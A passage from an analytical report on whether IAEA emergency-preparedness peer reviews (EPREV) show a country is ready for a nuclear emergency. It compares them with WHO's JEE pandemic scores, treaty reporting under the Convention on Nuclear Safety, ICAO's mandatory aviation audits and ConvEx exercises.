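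Funding matters most when closing a gap requires equipment. Slovenia was getting the remaining parts for the monitor at its waste store through the IAEA's technical cooperation programme, so the agency was helping to close a gap its own reviewers had found. Poorer host countries presumably depend on such help much more.

There is less evidence of pressure from neighbours. Some emergency planning zones cross the border between Canada and the United States, and an American expert was on Canada's follow-up team, so at least one neighbour saw the progress directly. If governments press a neighbouring country to close particular findings, they probably do it in private.

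Parliaments can delay action on recommendations as well as press for it. One of Slovenia's open recommendations concerned the arrangements for ending an emergency, such as who takes over responsibility and how people receive compensation. The regulator and the environment ministry were drafting these arrangements in 2022, but they also needed a change in legislation. The follow-up team recorded that there was no timeline for completing them.

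## Does a good review mean a state is ready?

A government might cite a good EPREV report to assure its public or a worried neighbouring country that it is ready for a nuclear emergency. The report supports that claim only if the reviewers found the important gaps, the government then closed them, and countries that close such gaps respond better in real emergencies.

The evidence gets thinner at each of these steps. Reviewers clearly find real gaps, such as Slovenia's lack of a procedure for identifying people at higher risk of cancer after an accident, but what share they find is much less clear. Governments close many of the gaps that reviewers identify, but often more slowly than the official totals suggest. Serious nuclear emergencies are rare, so there is almost no direct evidence on whether reviewed countries respond better. The best indirect evidence comes from public health, where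 about a hundred countries had a similar review in the years around the start of the COVID-19 pandemic.

### The IAEA's own measures of success

The IAEA's guidelines contain eleven performance indicators for judging each EPREV mission:

| What the IAEA measures | Target | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the host's advance documents | Complete, with the main information reviewers need | Reviewers' marks and a checklist |
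| Findings behind recommendations that the self-assessment had already identified | 75% | Self-assessment and final report |
| Priority issues already in the first-impressions reports | 50% | Those reports and the final report |
| Time for reviewers to read the documents | 45 days | EPRIMS |
| Make-up of the team | A set mix of experience | IAEA's database of experts |
| Host's opinion of the mission | Every participant finds it effective and objective | Questionnaire |
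| Team's opinion of the mission | Every member rates it "effective" or better | Questionnaire |
| Time to deliver the final report | 12 weeks | Delivery date |
| Time to produce the action plan | 2 months | Delivery date |
| Actions taken before the follow-up | 100% | Host's own report and EPRIMS |
| Findings repeated from an earlier EPREV | 0 | Report of the later mission |

Seven of the eleven targets concern documents, staffing, speed or satisfaction. Two compare what people had noticed before the mission with what the final report contains, and two concern whether the host acted afterwards. None uses the results of an exercise or a real emergency, so a mission could meet every target without anyone learning whether the country had got better at responding.

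The target of 75 per cent is the most interesting one, because the same figure can describe a very good mission or a poor one. Imagine two countries that each have 20 real gaps in their arrangements:

| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Gaps the host reports in its self-assessment | 15 | 6 |
| Gaps the reviewers turn into recommendations | 20 | 8 |
| Recommendations already in the self-assessment | 15 | 6 |
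| Match | 75% | 75% |
| Gaps that nobody finds | 0 | 12 |

The IAEA would record the same success in two different cases. In one, a country assesses itself thoroughly, and the reviewers find everything it missed. In the other, a country overlooks most of its problems, and the reviewers mainly follow the list of those it did find.

A high match can also mean that the mission added little. If the self-assessment had already identified every problem, the match would be 100 per cent, well above the target, and the reviewers would have told the host nothing new. The mission could still be useful, because a foreign team's agreement can give the host leverage over other ministries. The IAEA describes the indicator as a measure of how efficient the preparation was, and it has no indicator of how much the reviewers discovered.

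The agency could estimate how much its reviewers miss by sending two teams that don't see each other's work. Suppose the first team found 20 gaps, the second found 15, and 10 appeared on both lists. The second team would have caught half of the first team's gaps, so it probably caught about half of all the gaps, which implies a total of around 30. Together the teams would have found 25, leaving about five undiscovered. Ecologists use much the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. The self-assessment can't replace one of the teams, because the reviewers read it before they arrive. Even two separate teams would probably both miss problems that interviews don't reveal, such as slow decisions, so the estimate would be too low, but it would still be much better than none.

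The questionnaire for the host has a different weakness, because the officials who fill it in have just received the team's criticism. At the exit meeting, the IAEA coordinator asks them to mark the mission from 1 to 5 on its effectiveness, its objectivity, its consistent use of the standards, the justification for its findings and the competence of the reviewers. These are sensible questions, and an unjustified finding would deserve a low mark. But a team that wants full marks has one more reason to soften its criticism by writing "should consider" instead of "should".

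The measures of follow-through are also less rigorous than they seem. The IAEA calculates the share of actions taken from the host's own report and its entries in EPRIMS, not from the follow-up team's conclusions. The count of repeated findings includes only those repeated from earlier EPREVs, so the coordination advice that Finland received from an IRRS team in 2022 and again from its EPREV team in 2026 would not count as a repeat.

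The IAEA does monitor its reviews in other ways. The Director General's report for the year to June 2025 describes an internal committee on peer reviews, which met that April to recommend improvements and monitor effectiveness. The agency was also analysing feedback from its missions on the safety of nuclear sites against external hazards, partly to measure their effectiveness. This work may well improve the reviews, but the IAEA also promotes them to governments, so outsiders would have more reason to trust an independent evaluation.

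According to the same report, the IAEA has designed narrower IRRS missions for countries that have completed two full cycles, each with a main mission and a follow-up, because another full review might produce few findings where little has changed. There could be few findings because these countries have fixed most of what was wrong, or because the reviewers have already found most of what their method can find. Outside observers can't tell which, so a short list of recommendations in a country's third review is weaker evidence of readiness than it appears.

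### Barakah and Fukushima

On 17 May 2026, a drone strike set fire to an electrical generator outside the inner perimeter of the Barakah nuclear power plant in the United Arab Emirates. Unit 3, one of the plant's four reactors, lost the grid power that normally runs its cooling and safety equipment, and emergency diesel generators took over. The government told the IAEA that radiation levels were normal and nobody was hurt. According to World Nuclear News, workers restored grid power soon afterwards.

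The country had hosted an EPREV and had asked for a follow-up in 2019, three years before unit 3 started up, so its good response in 2026 might look like a success for peer review.

An IAEA team of six visited from 12 to 20 October 2026, at the government's request. It inspected the damaged areas and the main emergency facilities, and met senior staff from the plant and the regulator. The team praised the restoration of power, the regulator's oversight and the training of operators. It also recommended strengthening emergency arrangements, making critical infrastructure more resilient and improving coordination between safety bodies and security bodies.

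This is good evidence that the plant's staff and the grid's field operators did their jobs, but weak evidence about the national arrangements that an EPREV reviews. No radiation escaped, so nobody had to measure contamination in food, treat irradiated patients or decide whether to evacuate a town. The government had to notify the IAEA and did so, but most of the national response went untested. The event mainly tested the on-site response, which OSART missions review instead.

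The October team was not fully independent either. Its leader, Amgad Shokr, directs the Incident and Emergency Centre, the office that runs EPREV, and the head of the Emirati regulator said that the country developed its emergency system "in close cooperation with the IAEA". The agency's Director General, Rafael Grossi, had praised the speed of the response during a visit in June, according to Emarat Al Youm's *«الدولية للطاقة الذرية» تشيد بقدرات الإمارات في الجاهزية والاستجابة للطوارئ* (2026). The team would have found it awkward to disagree with him four months later. Its conclusion may be right, but an independent investigation would carry more weight.

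An IRRS team reviewed Japan's nuclear regulation in 2007, less than four years before the Fukushima accident, and advised the country to clarify the roles of its regulator and its Nuclear Safety Commission. Apparently no follow-up mission had taken place by March 2011. After the accident, IAEA experts again stressed clear roles and regulatory independence. The 2007 team had found a real weakness, but that was not enough to get it fixed. However, the team reviewed regulation, not tsunami defences or evacuation, so Fukushima doesn't show how an EPREV would have rated Japan's emergency arrangements.

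### A larger test from public health

Single events like these cannot answer the question, because nobody knows how the country would have responded without a review. A better test would compare many countries that faced the same emergency after receiving different review results. COVID-19 made this comparison possible for the Joint External Evaluation (JEE), the World Health Organization's review of preparedness for health emergencies.

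WHO published the first JEE tool in February 2016, after the Ebola epidemic in West Africa. The review checks whether a country has the core capacities that the International Health Regulations of 2005 require to prevent, detect and respond to threats that could cross borders. Like an EPREV, it is voluntary and starts with a self-assessment. An independent team then evaluates the country with a standard tool, as MEDBOX's *Joint External Evaluation Open WHO* explains. By the end of May 2022, 116 countries had completed a JEE, according to WHO's *Joint external evaluation tool*. Missions have continued since then, including one to Zimbabwe in September 2025, according to WHO's list *Joint External Evaluation*, updated in May 2026.

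Unlike an EPREV, the JEE gives scores. Before the pandemic, it scored countries from 1 to 5 on 49 indicators in 19 technical areas, such as laboratories, immunisation and emergency operations centres. A country got a 1 if it had nothing in place, a 3 if it had developed the capacity, and a 5 if it could also sustain it over the long term.

Researchers usually average these scores and convert the result to a scale of 0 to 100. On one common version of the scale, 80 or more means "better prepared" and less than 40 means "not ready". WHO designed the scores to let a country track its own progress, not to rank countries, but researchers could also use them to check whether countries with higher scores had fewer deaths.

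#### Studies that found no benefit

Early evidence from COVID-19 did not clearly show that countries with better review scores had fewer deaths. In *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score*, Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues (2020) compared JEE scores from 96 countries with COVID-19 deaths up to 1 July 2020. Each extra JEE point was associated with 1 per cent fewer deaths per million, but the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 4 per cent fewer to 2 per cent more, so they could not distinguish the effect from zero. Age had a much stronger association, with about 10 per cent more deaths for each extra percentage point of the population aged 65 or over.

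They also looked at how quickly countries detected their first case. Detection speed is closer to what a preparedness review should predict, since it depends less on a population's age and health. The number of infected travellers expected from China explained most of the differences between countries, and the JEE score explained very little more.

Jain, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Joint External Evaluation scores and communicable disease deaths*, followed 91 countries for a year and allowed for age, access to health care, health spending and the strictness of government restrictions. At three months, countries with higher scores had recorded more COVID-19 deaths, by roughly 5 per cent for each percentage point of the score. By six and twelve months there was no statistically significant link in either direction. (The paper gives the twelve-month figure as negative in its summary and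 positive in its results table. The positive version fits the published confidence interval, and neither would be significant.)

Adjusting for how strict each government's restrictions were may have hidden some of the benefit of being prepared. If a well-prepared government imposes restrictions earlier because its laboratories warn it sooner, comparing it only with governments that had equally strict restrictions leaves out that benefit.

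The most ambitious study was by Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues (2022), in *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19*. It covered 177 countries and territories up to September 2021, although only those that had volunteered for a JEE had scores. Bollyky and colleagues used estimates of infections and deaths that included unreported ones, and analysed the infection rate separately from the share of infected people who died. They adjusted for factors such as age, income, altitude, obesity and air pollution. Neither the JEE score nor its components were meaningfully associated with either outcome.

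Countries where more people said that most others could be trusted did have lower infection rates, and this explained about 16 per cent of the variation in infection rates between countries. Trust in government explained about 7 per cent. If the link were causal, raising every country at least to Denmark's level of trust between people might have cut global infections by 40 per cent. But trusting societies differ from others in many ways, so it is far from certain that the link is causal. Bollyky and colleagues set a demanding threshold for significance because they were testing 28 factors, so they could have missed a modest effect of preparedness.

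In *Evaluation of joint external evaluation to COVID-19 and other infectious diseases mortality* (2024), Lee, Kim and colleagues reached a similar conclusion for 96 countries, but their COVID-19 results deserve little weight. Their summary table gives an average of 276,323 deaths per million people and a maximum above three million per million, which is impossible. Some columns are presumably mislabelled, and readers can't be sure which results belong to which outcome.

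#### Counting the deaths properly

A country with good laboratories and registries will record more of its COVID-19 deaths. It will also tend to score well on the JEE, which partly measures laboratories and surveillance. A study that relies on official figures can therefore make prepared countries look worse than they were.

*Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* (Ledesma, Papanicolas and colleagues, 2024) estimated that high-income countries reported about 75 per cent of their COVID-19 deaths up to the end of 2021, compared with 9 per cent in sub-Saharan Africa. If two countries each lost 1,000 people per million, the better-prepared one might report 750 deaths per million and the other 90, so the better-prepared country would appear to have a death rate about eight times higher.

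Ledesma and colleagues calculated the link between JEE scores and deaths in three ways, each time allowing for national income. A ratio below 1 means that a country with a 10 per cent higher score had fewer deaths:

| Deaths 300 days into a country's epidemic | Ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As officially reported | 1.06 | 0.93 to 1.21 |
| Estimated total, including unreported deaths | 0.92 | 0.81 to 1.05 |
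| Estimated total, adjusted for the population's age | 0.85 | 0.75 to 0.97 |

After both corrections, a 10 per cent higher score was associated with 15 per cent fewer deaths. This suggests that much of the early disappointment with the JEE came from bad data.

Detection was the part of the JEE that best predicted deaths, with a 10 per cent higher score associated with 27 per cent fewer deaths. The same difference in the response score was associated with only 4 per cent fewer deaths, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Having a laboratory network seems to have been a better predictor than having arrangements for an emergency response. This is discouraging for anyone hoping to use an EPREV as evidence of readiness, since most of its requirements concern the response.

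There are also reasons to be cautious about the positive result. The total deaths are estimates from a statistical model. Where a country's records are poor, the model relies on data from neighbouring places and other facts about the country. If those facts also reflect the strength of its health system, the model could create some of the link that the researchers found. When Ledesma and colleagues used estimates of excess deaths from WHO and *The Economist* to check whether better-prepared countries reported deaths more completely, the association with JEE scores was no longer clear.

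Bollyky and colleagues used estimates from the same institute but found no benefit from a higher score. They studied a longer period, which included vaccines and new variants, and adjusted for many more factors. Either choice might explain the difference. But if the benefit appears or disappears depending on reasonable choices by the researchers, one shouldn't rely on it heavily.

#### Preparedness or wealth?

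A preparedness score may also be mostly a measure of how rich and well run a country is. Jain and colleagues found a median JEE score of 75 per cent in high-income countries and 37 per cent in lower-middle-income ones. Rich countries have advantages in a pandemic that don't come from peer review.

The most recent evidence concerns the Global Health Security Index, a separate ranking of 195 countries produced by two American organisations with *The Economist*'s research arm. Its scores correlate strongly with JEE scores (0.82, where 1 would be a perfect correlation). *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2026) compared the index with excess deaths in 59 countries. Countries with higher scores tended to have fewer excess deaths in 2020 and 2021. But when the paper separated advanced economies from emerging ones, the link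 weakened and was no longer statistically significant in most years.

Splitting 59 countries into two groups makes any real effect harder to detect, so this doesn't prove that preparedness is useless. It does suggest that comparing a rich, well-prepared country with a poor, badly prepared one reveals little about the value of preparedness. Comparing similar countries is fairer, but the result can depend on the date chosen. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, found that in the larger EU countries and the United Kingdom, higher scores went with more deaths early in the pandemic, had no link to deaths by the end of 2020, and went with fewer deaths by July 2021.

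#### Ordinary outbreaks

JEE scores correlate better with outcomes for familiar diseases. Jain and colleagues found that each extra percentage point in a country's score was associated with about 3 per cent fewer deaths from communicable diseases in 2019, after allowing for age, wealth, access to health care, democracy and tourism. *Analyzing self-evaluation capacity scores related to infectious disease control* describes an earlier study that linked a 10 per cent rise in countries' ratings of their own capacities to between 14 and 20 per cent fewer cross-border disease incidents from 2010 to 2016.

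Some of this link comes from what the JEE measures. It scores immunisation, so a country with a good vaccination programme gets a higher score and also has fewer deaths from measles. But the difference between familiar diseases and COVID-19 makes sense. For a known disease, a country needs tests, trained staff and procedures that already exist, and reviewers can check for all of them. For COVID-19, countries also had to expand testing enormously, make political decisions with poor information and persuade people to change how they lived. Jain and colleagues note that the JEE looks mainly at whether a capacity exists, not at how good it is or whether the country could deliver it fast enough.

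#### What the defenders say

Stoto, Nelson and Kraemer (2023), in *Does it matter that standard preparedness indices did not predict COVID-19 outcomes?*, give the fullest defence of the scores. Besides pointing to undercounting, they argue that the death toll at one date is a crude measure of success. It ignores the economic and social damage that governments were also trying to limit, and it can hide a policy that worked well for one group or for a few months. They also point out that the scores leave out political leadership and public trust, without which a country may not use the capacities it has.

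They argue mainly that the JEE exists to find gaps and direct money towards them, and that its capacities are necessary but not sufficient for a good response. On this view, asking whether the score predicted deaths is a bit like asking whether a car's safety inspection predicted who would crash. Working brakes matter even if speed, weather and drink explain most of the differences in who crashes.

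This argument supports holding reviews, and I don't think the pandemic studies give any country a reason to stop inviting them. But it gives little support for treating the results as proof of readiness. If leadership and trust can outweigh everything the reviewers examined, another government can't infer from a high score that the country will cope. The claim that the capacities are necessary also needs evidence, because a review could easily include some that matter a great deal and others that hardly matter.

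An independent panel that examined the world's handling of COVID-19 called for a more radical change, to measures of preparedness closer to "operational capacities in real-world stress situations", including the points where coordination and decisions might fail.

WHO began revising the JEE in early 2021 and published a third edition in 2022, with 56 indicators instead of 49. The new edition gives financing its own technical area and merges emergency preparedness with emergency operations centres. It still has 19 technical areas, and those on food safety, chemicals and radiation did not change. These are reasonable improvements, but the main changes that WHO lists do not include a timed test or an unannounced exercise. The tool still relies mainly on judging what a country has in place.

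### How much of this applies to EPREV

The same studies would be hard to run on EPREV, because its reports give no overall score, the IAEA warns against comparing the number of findings, and nuclear emergencies are much rarer than outbreaks. Even if each country had a 1% chance of a serious emergency each year, the 43 that had hosted an EPREV by 2019 would have only about four in a decade. Those might range from a radioactive source stolen from a hospital to a damaged reactor, so they would be almost impossible to compare.

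An EPREV might predict performance better than the JEE did. Planners know where the reactors are and roughly how far a severe release could spread, and they can set in advance the radiation dose at which people should shelter or leave. In early 2020, governments did not know what share of infected people would die. A nuclear emergency would also usually affect a smaller area and involve fewer organisations than a pandemic.

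The JEE's better record with familiar diseases suggests that an EPREV is most informative about emergencies like those the state has planned for. If a scrapyard worker finds a radioactive source, the response depends largely on things reviewers can check, such as a contact point that answers the phone, a team with working detectors and a hospital that recognises radiation injuries. The response to a severe reactor accident would also depend on whether ministers ordered an evacuation before they were sure it was needed, and whether several hundred thousand people followed instructions. Reviewers can't learn from interviews whether people will believe a ministry's warning, even if they can check that it has a plan for issuing one.

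## Adding obligation or witnessed tests

Four changes might strengthen voluntary review: obliging states to be reviewed, publishing the results, attaching consequences to them, or requiring a test in front of observers. These changes address different problems. An obligation would bring in the large nuclear states that have apparently never hosted an EPREV, but a compulsory mission that still relied on interviews would be no better than a voluntary one at showing how quickly a ministry can order an evacuation. A test could show that, but only in states that agreed to take it.

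### Proposals for obligatory reviews in 2011

Supporters of compulsory review had their best opportunity after the Fukushima accident of March 2011. According to *A Failed Effort to Toughen Nuclear Safety Standards* (Hibbs, 2015), Russia and Switzerland were the first to call for making the IAEA's reviews and standards mandatory, and the agency made similar proposals. Governments discussed several versions of these proposals at a ministerial conference in Vienna that June.

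Switzerland made the most demanding proposal. In a working paper, Switzerland (2011) proposed an IRRS mission to every national regulator and an OSART mission to every nuclear power plant once a decade, as well as reviews of plant design. The IAEA would publish the reports, leaving out confidential information, and set deadlines for carrying out the recommendations. If a state did not carry them out, the Director General would tell the other member states. Switzerland wanted these requirements in a protocol to the Convention on Nuclear Safety, the main treaty on the safety of nuclear power plants. The proposed compulsory missions did not include EPREV.

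Yukiya Amano, then Director General of the IAEA, made a more modest proposal that countries with nuclear power agree to periodic reviews of their plants, regulators and emergency preparedness. Because the agency could not visit all 440 operating reactors within a few years, he suggested that it review one plant in ten, chosen at random, over about three years. States would consent in advance to a review of any of their plants, so the plan would not require amending a treaty.

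If the IAEA had repeated this draw every three years, a given plant would still have had about a one in three chance of going 30 years without a review. But its operator could never have known in which years it could safely neglect preparedness. Random selection would also have avoided a weakness of EPREV, where the host helps choose the sites reviewers see.

The IAEA's *Chairpersons' Summaries* (2011) of the conference contain the suggestion that came closest to making EPREV compulsory. It was to consider mandatory OSART, EPREV and IRRS missions, with public results, for every country operating or building a nuclear power plant. The text wrongly describes EPREV as a "plant specific" service, so participants may not have been thinking mainly about national emergency arrangements. The session on emergencies asked only that states consider regular EPREVs.

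The same summaries contain an idea that is much easier to carry out, which was to identify the nuclear power countries that had and had not taken part in IAEA reviews. The IAEA could do this for EPREV today from its own records, without asking any state to host a review.

### Who objected, and what the IAEA adopted

Opponents mostly appealed to sovereignty. France's ecology minister said in June that sovereignty concerns made some countries wary of giving the IAEA more power, according to CHEManager's *UN Atom Chief Yukiya Amano Urges Nuclear Safety Inspections, Tests*. *Is the Nuclear Renaissance Over* (Lysenko, 2011) describes a more commercial worry in Argentina and Brazil, which feared that the countries holding the key technologies would impose particular technologies or rigid standards on countries still developing nuclear energy.

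The IAEA weakened its plan over the summer. Reuters' *UN nuclear safety proposals weakened* (2011) compares the wording of two drafts:

| Subject | Earlier draft | Draft of 29 August 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Peer reviews in general | Countries would "commit to periodically invite" them | Countries would be "strongly encouraged to voluntarily host" them |
| Reviews of plant operation | Each nuclear power country would host at least one OSART mission within three years | The same, with the word "voluntarily" added |

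The agency had dropped the 10 per cent target and the random selection by the time its Board adopted the plan by consensus on 13 September 2011. Fredrik Dahl of Reuters listed Germany, France, Switzerland, Singapore, Canada and Denmark among the countries that found the plan too weak. He listed the United States, India, China and Pakistan among those that had resisted compulsory outside inspections. Diplomats blamed American pressure in particular, according to Energy Daily's *Post Fukushima UN action plan approved*. The American ambassador argued that states should first complete their own safety assessments and act on them. The point about timing was reasonable, since many of the experts needed for foreign reviews were busy at home that year.

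A country's position on compulsory reviews was a poor guide to whether it would host one. Pakistan opposed compulsory inspections but hosted an EPREV in the same year. France wanted stricter international rules and Britain supported Amano's proposal, but neither appears to have hosted an EPREV, which both could have invited at any time since. Governments may object more to losing the choice than to the visit.

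### The talks that led to the Vienna Declaration

ENSI, the Swiss regulator, was still arguing for compulsory missions in May 2012, in its *Implementation of the Obligations of the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2012). That August, the parties to the convention held a special meeting on the lessons of Fukushima. According to the IAEA's *Final Summary Report* (2012), Switzerland and Russia had each proposed amendments to the treaty, and the parties referred them to a working group. The parties did agree on new guidance asking countries to include in their national reports the results of any peer reviews and how they had responded.

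By December 2013 Switzerland had changed its approach, and its new amendment concerned the design of power plants and contained no duty to host reviews. The text in the IAEA's *Summary Report* (2015) would have required states to design and build plants to prevent accidents and avoid long-term off-site contamination, and to apply the same objectives to existing plants when deciding on improvements. The outcome in 2015 is therefore only indirect evidence of how governments would vote on compulsory review.

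The United States and Russia opposed this amendment, according to Nasralla (2015), in *U.S. derails amendment to toughen nuclear safety pact*. Russia had itself proposed compulsory reviews four years earlier. The opponents had several arguments:

- Owners of old reactors might have to close them, because modernising them would be too expensive or technically impossible.
- Parliaments would take years to ratify an amendment, while countries could improve safety sooner without one.
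- A more punishing treaty might put off countries that were already reluctant to take a full part in its peer reviews.

The second argument had a good precedent. Hibbs points out that states agreed in 2005 to amend the treaty on protecting nuclear material from theft and sabotage, but ten years later too few had ratified the change for it to take effect. The Swiss amendment would have needed a two-thirds majority and then ratification by three-quarters of the parties. Hans Wanner, head of the Swiss regulator, accepted that some countries could hardly have ratified it, but also said many feared the cost of refitting old plants.

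The parties had voted by a two-thirds majority to hold a conference on the amendment, but those preparing it decided to proceed by consensus, so a few determined opponents were able to block the text. On 9 February 2015 the conference adopted the Vienna Declaration on Nuclear Safety instead. The declaration applies the Swiss objectives to new plants. For existing plants, it calls for regular safety assessments and for improvements that are "reasonably practicable or achievable". It does not create the legal duty Switzerland had asked for, but the parties agreed to report on how they were implementing it and to question one another about it in peer review.

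Supporters of the declaration could say that it committed everyone, at least politically. Rafael Grossi, who chaired the conference as Argentina's ambassador and now leads the IAEA, warned that a split into two systems would be "a clear loss". A stricter treaty among willing countries would have created such a split and probably left out the two largest opponents.

There is little sign of a new push to make peer reviews compulsory. In the EEAS's *EU Statement on Agenda item 3* (2026), delivered to the IAEA's Board in September, the European Union encouraged all member states to use the agency's reviews but did not propose requiring them.

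### What EU law requires

The EU requires its members to do some of what Switzerland wanted all countries to do. Under its 2009 Nuclear Safety Directive, each member state must assess its regulator and legal framework at least once every ten years and invite an international peer review of them. Most use an IRRS mission for this review. Amendments in 2014 also require members to invite a review promptly after any accident that calls for protective measures off the site.

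The amended directive also requires topical peer reviews, in which all participating countries examine the same safety subject at the same time. These take place at least every six years, according to *Topical Peer Reviews* by ENSREG, the EU's group of nuclear regulators. Each regulator writes a national assessment, experts from the other countries review it, and the countries then act on the findings. The first review, from 2016 to 2018, covered reactor ageing, and the second, from 2021 to 2025, covered fire protection.

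Reviewing every country on the same subject has two advantages over an EPREV. A country cannot steer reviewers towards its strengths by choosing the scope, and reviewers can compare countries directly because they read about the same subject in all of them at once. The process is also more open, because the public can send governments written questions about their national reports. Experts and civil society asked more than 2,300 questions in the first round. Norway, Switzerland and Ukraine took part in that round although they are not EU members, so a compulsory scheme can also attract volunteers.

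However, the evidence is no stronger. In the first round, regulators based their national reports on self-assessments by the plants' operators, and much of the peer review was desk work. Neither of the first two reviews was about emergency preparedness, and regulators are still discussing the subject of the third, which is due to run from 2027 to 2031.

The EU can impose these duties because its members have already accepted common laws and a court that rules on them. A government that refused to hold a review could be taken to the EU's Court of Justice. The IAEA has no such court, so the EU's experience is better evidence of what obligation can achieve within a fairly close group of states than of what would work worldwide.

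### The Convention on Nuclear Safety

The Convention on Nuclear Safety, which came into force in 1996, comes closest to a worldwide duty. Its parties must report roughly every three years on how they meet its obligations, which include emergency preparedness. The other parties read the reports, send written questions and discuss the answers at a meeting in Vienna, but the review does not include a visit to the country.

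The IAEA's *Summary Report* (2026) on the meeting of April 2026 shows how well the 98 parties (97 states and Euratom, the EU's nuclear body) complied:

| What the parties did | Number of parties |
|---|---|
| Submitted a national report on time | 74 |
| Submitted it late | 11 |
| Submitted none | 13 |
| Attended the meeting | 87 |
| Attended but did not present their report | 8 |
| Asked no written questions beforehand | 33 |

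The failures are less serious than they look, because none of the 13 parties without a report has a nuclear power plant, and neither do most of the parties that reported late, though China was one of the late ones. The parties also submitted 85 reports in one round, while EPREV reached only 43 countries in its first 20 years. The parties asked 5,481 written questions and left only 79 unanswered. But Iran, which has a power reactor, is not a party, so the duty does not apply to it.

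The convention has no penalty for failing to submit a report. At the 2026 meeting, the parties responded to the missing reports by encouraging everyone to take part and asking the IAEA to continue its training. The presidents of the two previous review meetings had noticed a similar problem.

A duty to report also doesn't guarantee an accurate report. In 2010, the year before the Fukushima accident, Japan told the other parties that it "has ensured implementation" of the convention. Hibbs notes that Japan apparently fell short of the convention's standards at the time, including those on regulator independence and choosing safe sites. Also in 2010, a report by the United States' public audit office, listed in GAO's *Nuclear Safety*, found that most member countries thought the convention was strengthening safety worldwide.

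Countries have become more willing to publish their reports. According to World Nuclear News' *Greater transparency for nuclear safety convention*, reports from 78 countries were public after the 2017 meeting, up from 36 after the 2014 meeting. By the time of the 2026 meeting, only 12 parties had published theirs on the IAEA's website, but the agency was due to post the rest 90 days later unless a party objected. The IAEA also publishes EPREV reports unless the country objects.

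The conclusions about each country are not fully independent. Countries meet in groups that agree on each country's review report by consensus, so a government presumably has to accept the criticism of itself. The parties also found in 2026 that the groups had evaluated countries differently, despite new checklists.

#### Zaporizhzhya

The April meeting also faced a dispute over who should report on the Zaporizhzhya nuclear power plant in Ukraine, the largest in Europe, which Russian forces have occupied since March 2022. One party, clearly Ukraine, told the meeting that it could only partly meet its safety obligations because it had lost control of an installation through armed conflict. Russia had also tried to report on the plant, according to the UK government's *UK statement to the 10th Review Meeting* (2026). Britain rejected this and argued that only Ukraine was entitled to report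 on it under Article 4 of the convention.

The parties noted in a footnote that some of them disagreed about the reporting, and referred readers to a separate document for their statements. This allowed the meeting to adopt its summary. But a duty to report works only if everyone agrees which state is responsible for a facility, and here the parties did not agree about one of the most dangerous sites in the world.

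### How aviation audits became compulsory and public

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that sets standards for air travel, has gone much further than the IAEA by making its audits mandatory. They check whether each state can properly oversee its own airlines, pilots and aircraft. ICAO's *Evolution from voluntary assessment to mandatory audits*, a paper for the IAEA's June 2011 conference, describes how the audits began.

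| Year | Which states ICAO examined | Who could see the results |
|---|---|---|
| 1995–1997 | Volunteers | The state itself |
| 1999 | All member states | Other member states, in summary |
| 2004 | All, against a wider set of standards | Other member states in full, the public in summary |
| 2007 | No change | All member states, at once, for any serious concern left unresolved |
| 2010 | No change | ICAO's Assembly asked for a way to make serious concerns public |

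ICAO's voluntary safety assessments led to compulsory audits. ICAO carried out 67 of the voluntary assessments in two years and found widespread problems with safety oversight. Heads of national aviation authorities discussed the results in 1997 and called for a mandatory programme. ICAO's Assembly agreed in 1998, and the audits began in January 1999. Graham Warwick reported at the time that they applied to all 185 member states, and described them as the organisation's first "enforcement" powers.

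Two details made it easier for ICAO to apply the obligation evenly. ICAO paid for the audits from its regular budget instead of relying on donors, so it did not have to choose countries according to who would fund the visit. Every state also had to sign the same agreement with ICAO without changes, whereas an EPREV host negotiates its own terms of reference.

Publishing the audit results took longer. Under the early rules, the public could read an audit report only if the state released it, as Australia did with its 1999 report (Flight Safety Foundation, 2007). By mid-2008 every member state had agreed to publish something about its latest audit, but each could choose between a full report and a one-page chart. The Flight Safety Foundation (2008) left open whether this achieved much transparency. States apparently agreed more readily because they could still decide how much to reveal.

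Other governments can stop a country's airlines from landing after a bad ICAO audit, although ICAO itself cannot ground them. In 2015, after ICAO auditors found a significant safety concern in Thailand, Japan and South Korea blocked new flights by Thai carriers, and the United States downgraded its own safety rating of the country. Thailand reformed its aviation authority and recertified its airlines, and ICAO lifted the warning in 2017. A state worried about a neighbour's nuclear plant has no equivalent measure, because it cannot stop radioactive material from drifting across its border. This difference is probably the main reason audits have more force in aviation.

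The effect on safety is harder to measure. ICAO told the IAEA's conference that states fixed problems faster when the results were more transparent, which is plausible, but ICAO was judging its own programme. The audits also give each state a score for how fully it has put the required oversight in place, so ICAO can show whether compliance is improving. Any effect on crashes is difficult to isolate because ICAO audits every member, which leaves no comparable group of unaudited states, and because better aircraft and navigation were making flying safer anyway.

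### Exercises and tests

The audits and treaty reviews described so far mostly examine whether arrangements exist. Two other international schemes make people carry out a response.

#### ConvEx-3

The IAEA runs exercises called ConvEx to test how states and international organisations would work together under two treaties, one on notifying other countries of a nuclear accident and the other on providing assistance. Small exercises may only check that a national contact point answers a message. ConvEx-3, the largest type, takes place every few years and simulates a severe emergency.

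Romania hosted the latest exercise in June 2025, simulating an accident at its Cernavodă nuclear power plant. It lasted 36 hours and involved more than 75 countries and ten international organisations. Nobody can work that long without a break, so the organisations had to hand over to a second shift, which then had to understand decisions it had not made. This is a good test of staffing and record-keeping, which an EPREV would examine mainly by asking about them.

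An exercise like this can reveal that a country sent its notification late, filled in a form wrongly, gave the public different advice from its neighbour or had nobody available to accept foreign help. But there is no pass mark, and no country loses anything if its ministries perform badly. Governments also know the date in advance and choose how deeply to take part, so one that wants to avoid a demanding test can limit itself to receiving messages.

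These limits probably explain much of the wide participation. They also let organisers make the scenario difficult, since nobody loses a certificate for making an embarrassing mistake. The results are useful to participants, but another government could not use them as proof that a particular country was ready.

#### Classifying rescue teams

International search-and-rescue teams can fail the test used to classify them. After earthquakes in the 1980s, foreign teams arrived with very different skills and little coordination. In response, governments and rescue organisations set up the International Search and Rescue Advisory Group (INSARAG) under the United Nations in 1991. Since 2005, it has classified teams that want to work abroad, so that the government of a country hit by an earthquake knows what an incoming team can do.

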